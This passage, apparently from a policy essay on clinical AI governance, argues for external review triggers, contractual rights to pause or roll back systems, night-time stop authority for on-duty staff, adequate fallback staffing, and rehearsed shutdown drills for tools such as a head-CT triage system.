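The people best placed to notice a fault often have reasons not to act. A vendor loses income and reputation when a hospital turns its product off. A head of department may have promised savings, and a junior doctor may fear being blamed for a false alarm.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, propose that every important clinical AI system have at least one preset trigger for a formal review that a named person or body outside the team running it can invoke. This could be a safety office, an ethics committee or a patients' group. The hospital would write down what evidence that person or body needs and what they may do. Liu and Liu also want contracts to give hospitals the right and the practical means to pause, restrict or disable a system, and to return to an earlier version where feasible. They say a hospital should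 restrict or decline the use of a system if it can't get the conditions it needs for review. Nobody has yet shown that these proposals lead to faster or better stops.

An outside body can still be slow to act. Utah can cancel a prescribing pilot, but the state office will be closed when a fault appears at two in the morning. Whoever is on duty should therefore also be able to stop the system, and restarting it should require more people than stopping it. With 100 patients a day and the harm figures used earlier, a one-day delay in a necessary stop adds one harm on average, while a needless one-day stop adds half a harm that the system would have prevented. The hospital can limit the effects of mistakes by having the clinical lead review every stop the next morning, and it should promise not to punish staff for stops made in good faith.

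A service that cuts its staff can become unable to return to full review, even if its rules still allow it. In the earlier prescription example, checking all 100,000 monthly renewals takes about 20 full-time physicians, while checking a 10% sample takes two. If the service keeps only those two and an alarm then requires full review, they can check a tenth of the requests, and everyone else has to wait for their medicine. Managers will be under great pressure to dismiss the alarm. Before the service reduces its checking, it needs a standing arrangement for extra physicians or a limit on how many patients it takes on.

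### Why stops need rehearsal

A written plan can fail on details that nobody notices until someone tries it. The administrator's login may have expired, or the old version may not accept images from the new scanner. Outages in Oralytics tested its fallbacks, but those in a reliable hospital system may go untested for years.

A drill for the head-CT tool could run like this:

1. The safety office sends a practice alarm at night and records how long the named person takes to respond.
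2. That person turns the tool off, using only the access that she normally has.
3. Radiologists work from the unsorted list for an hour, while a colleague watches for urgent scans that are waiting too long.
4. Staff restore the tool and check that it scores the scans that arrived in the meantime.

With 100 patients a day, a drill that switches off a sound tool for an hour affects about four people and allows about 0.02 harms that the tool would have prevented. If the drill reveals a fault that would have delayed a real stop by two days, the hospital avoids two harms, about as many as a hundred such drills would allow. The first drill should use a copy of the system, since an untested restart is itself risky.

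Drills should include staff who joined after the hospital adopted the tool. They may never have sorted a night's scans without it, so the hospital should give them regular practice before counting them as part of the fallback.
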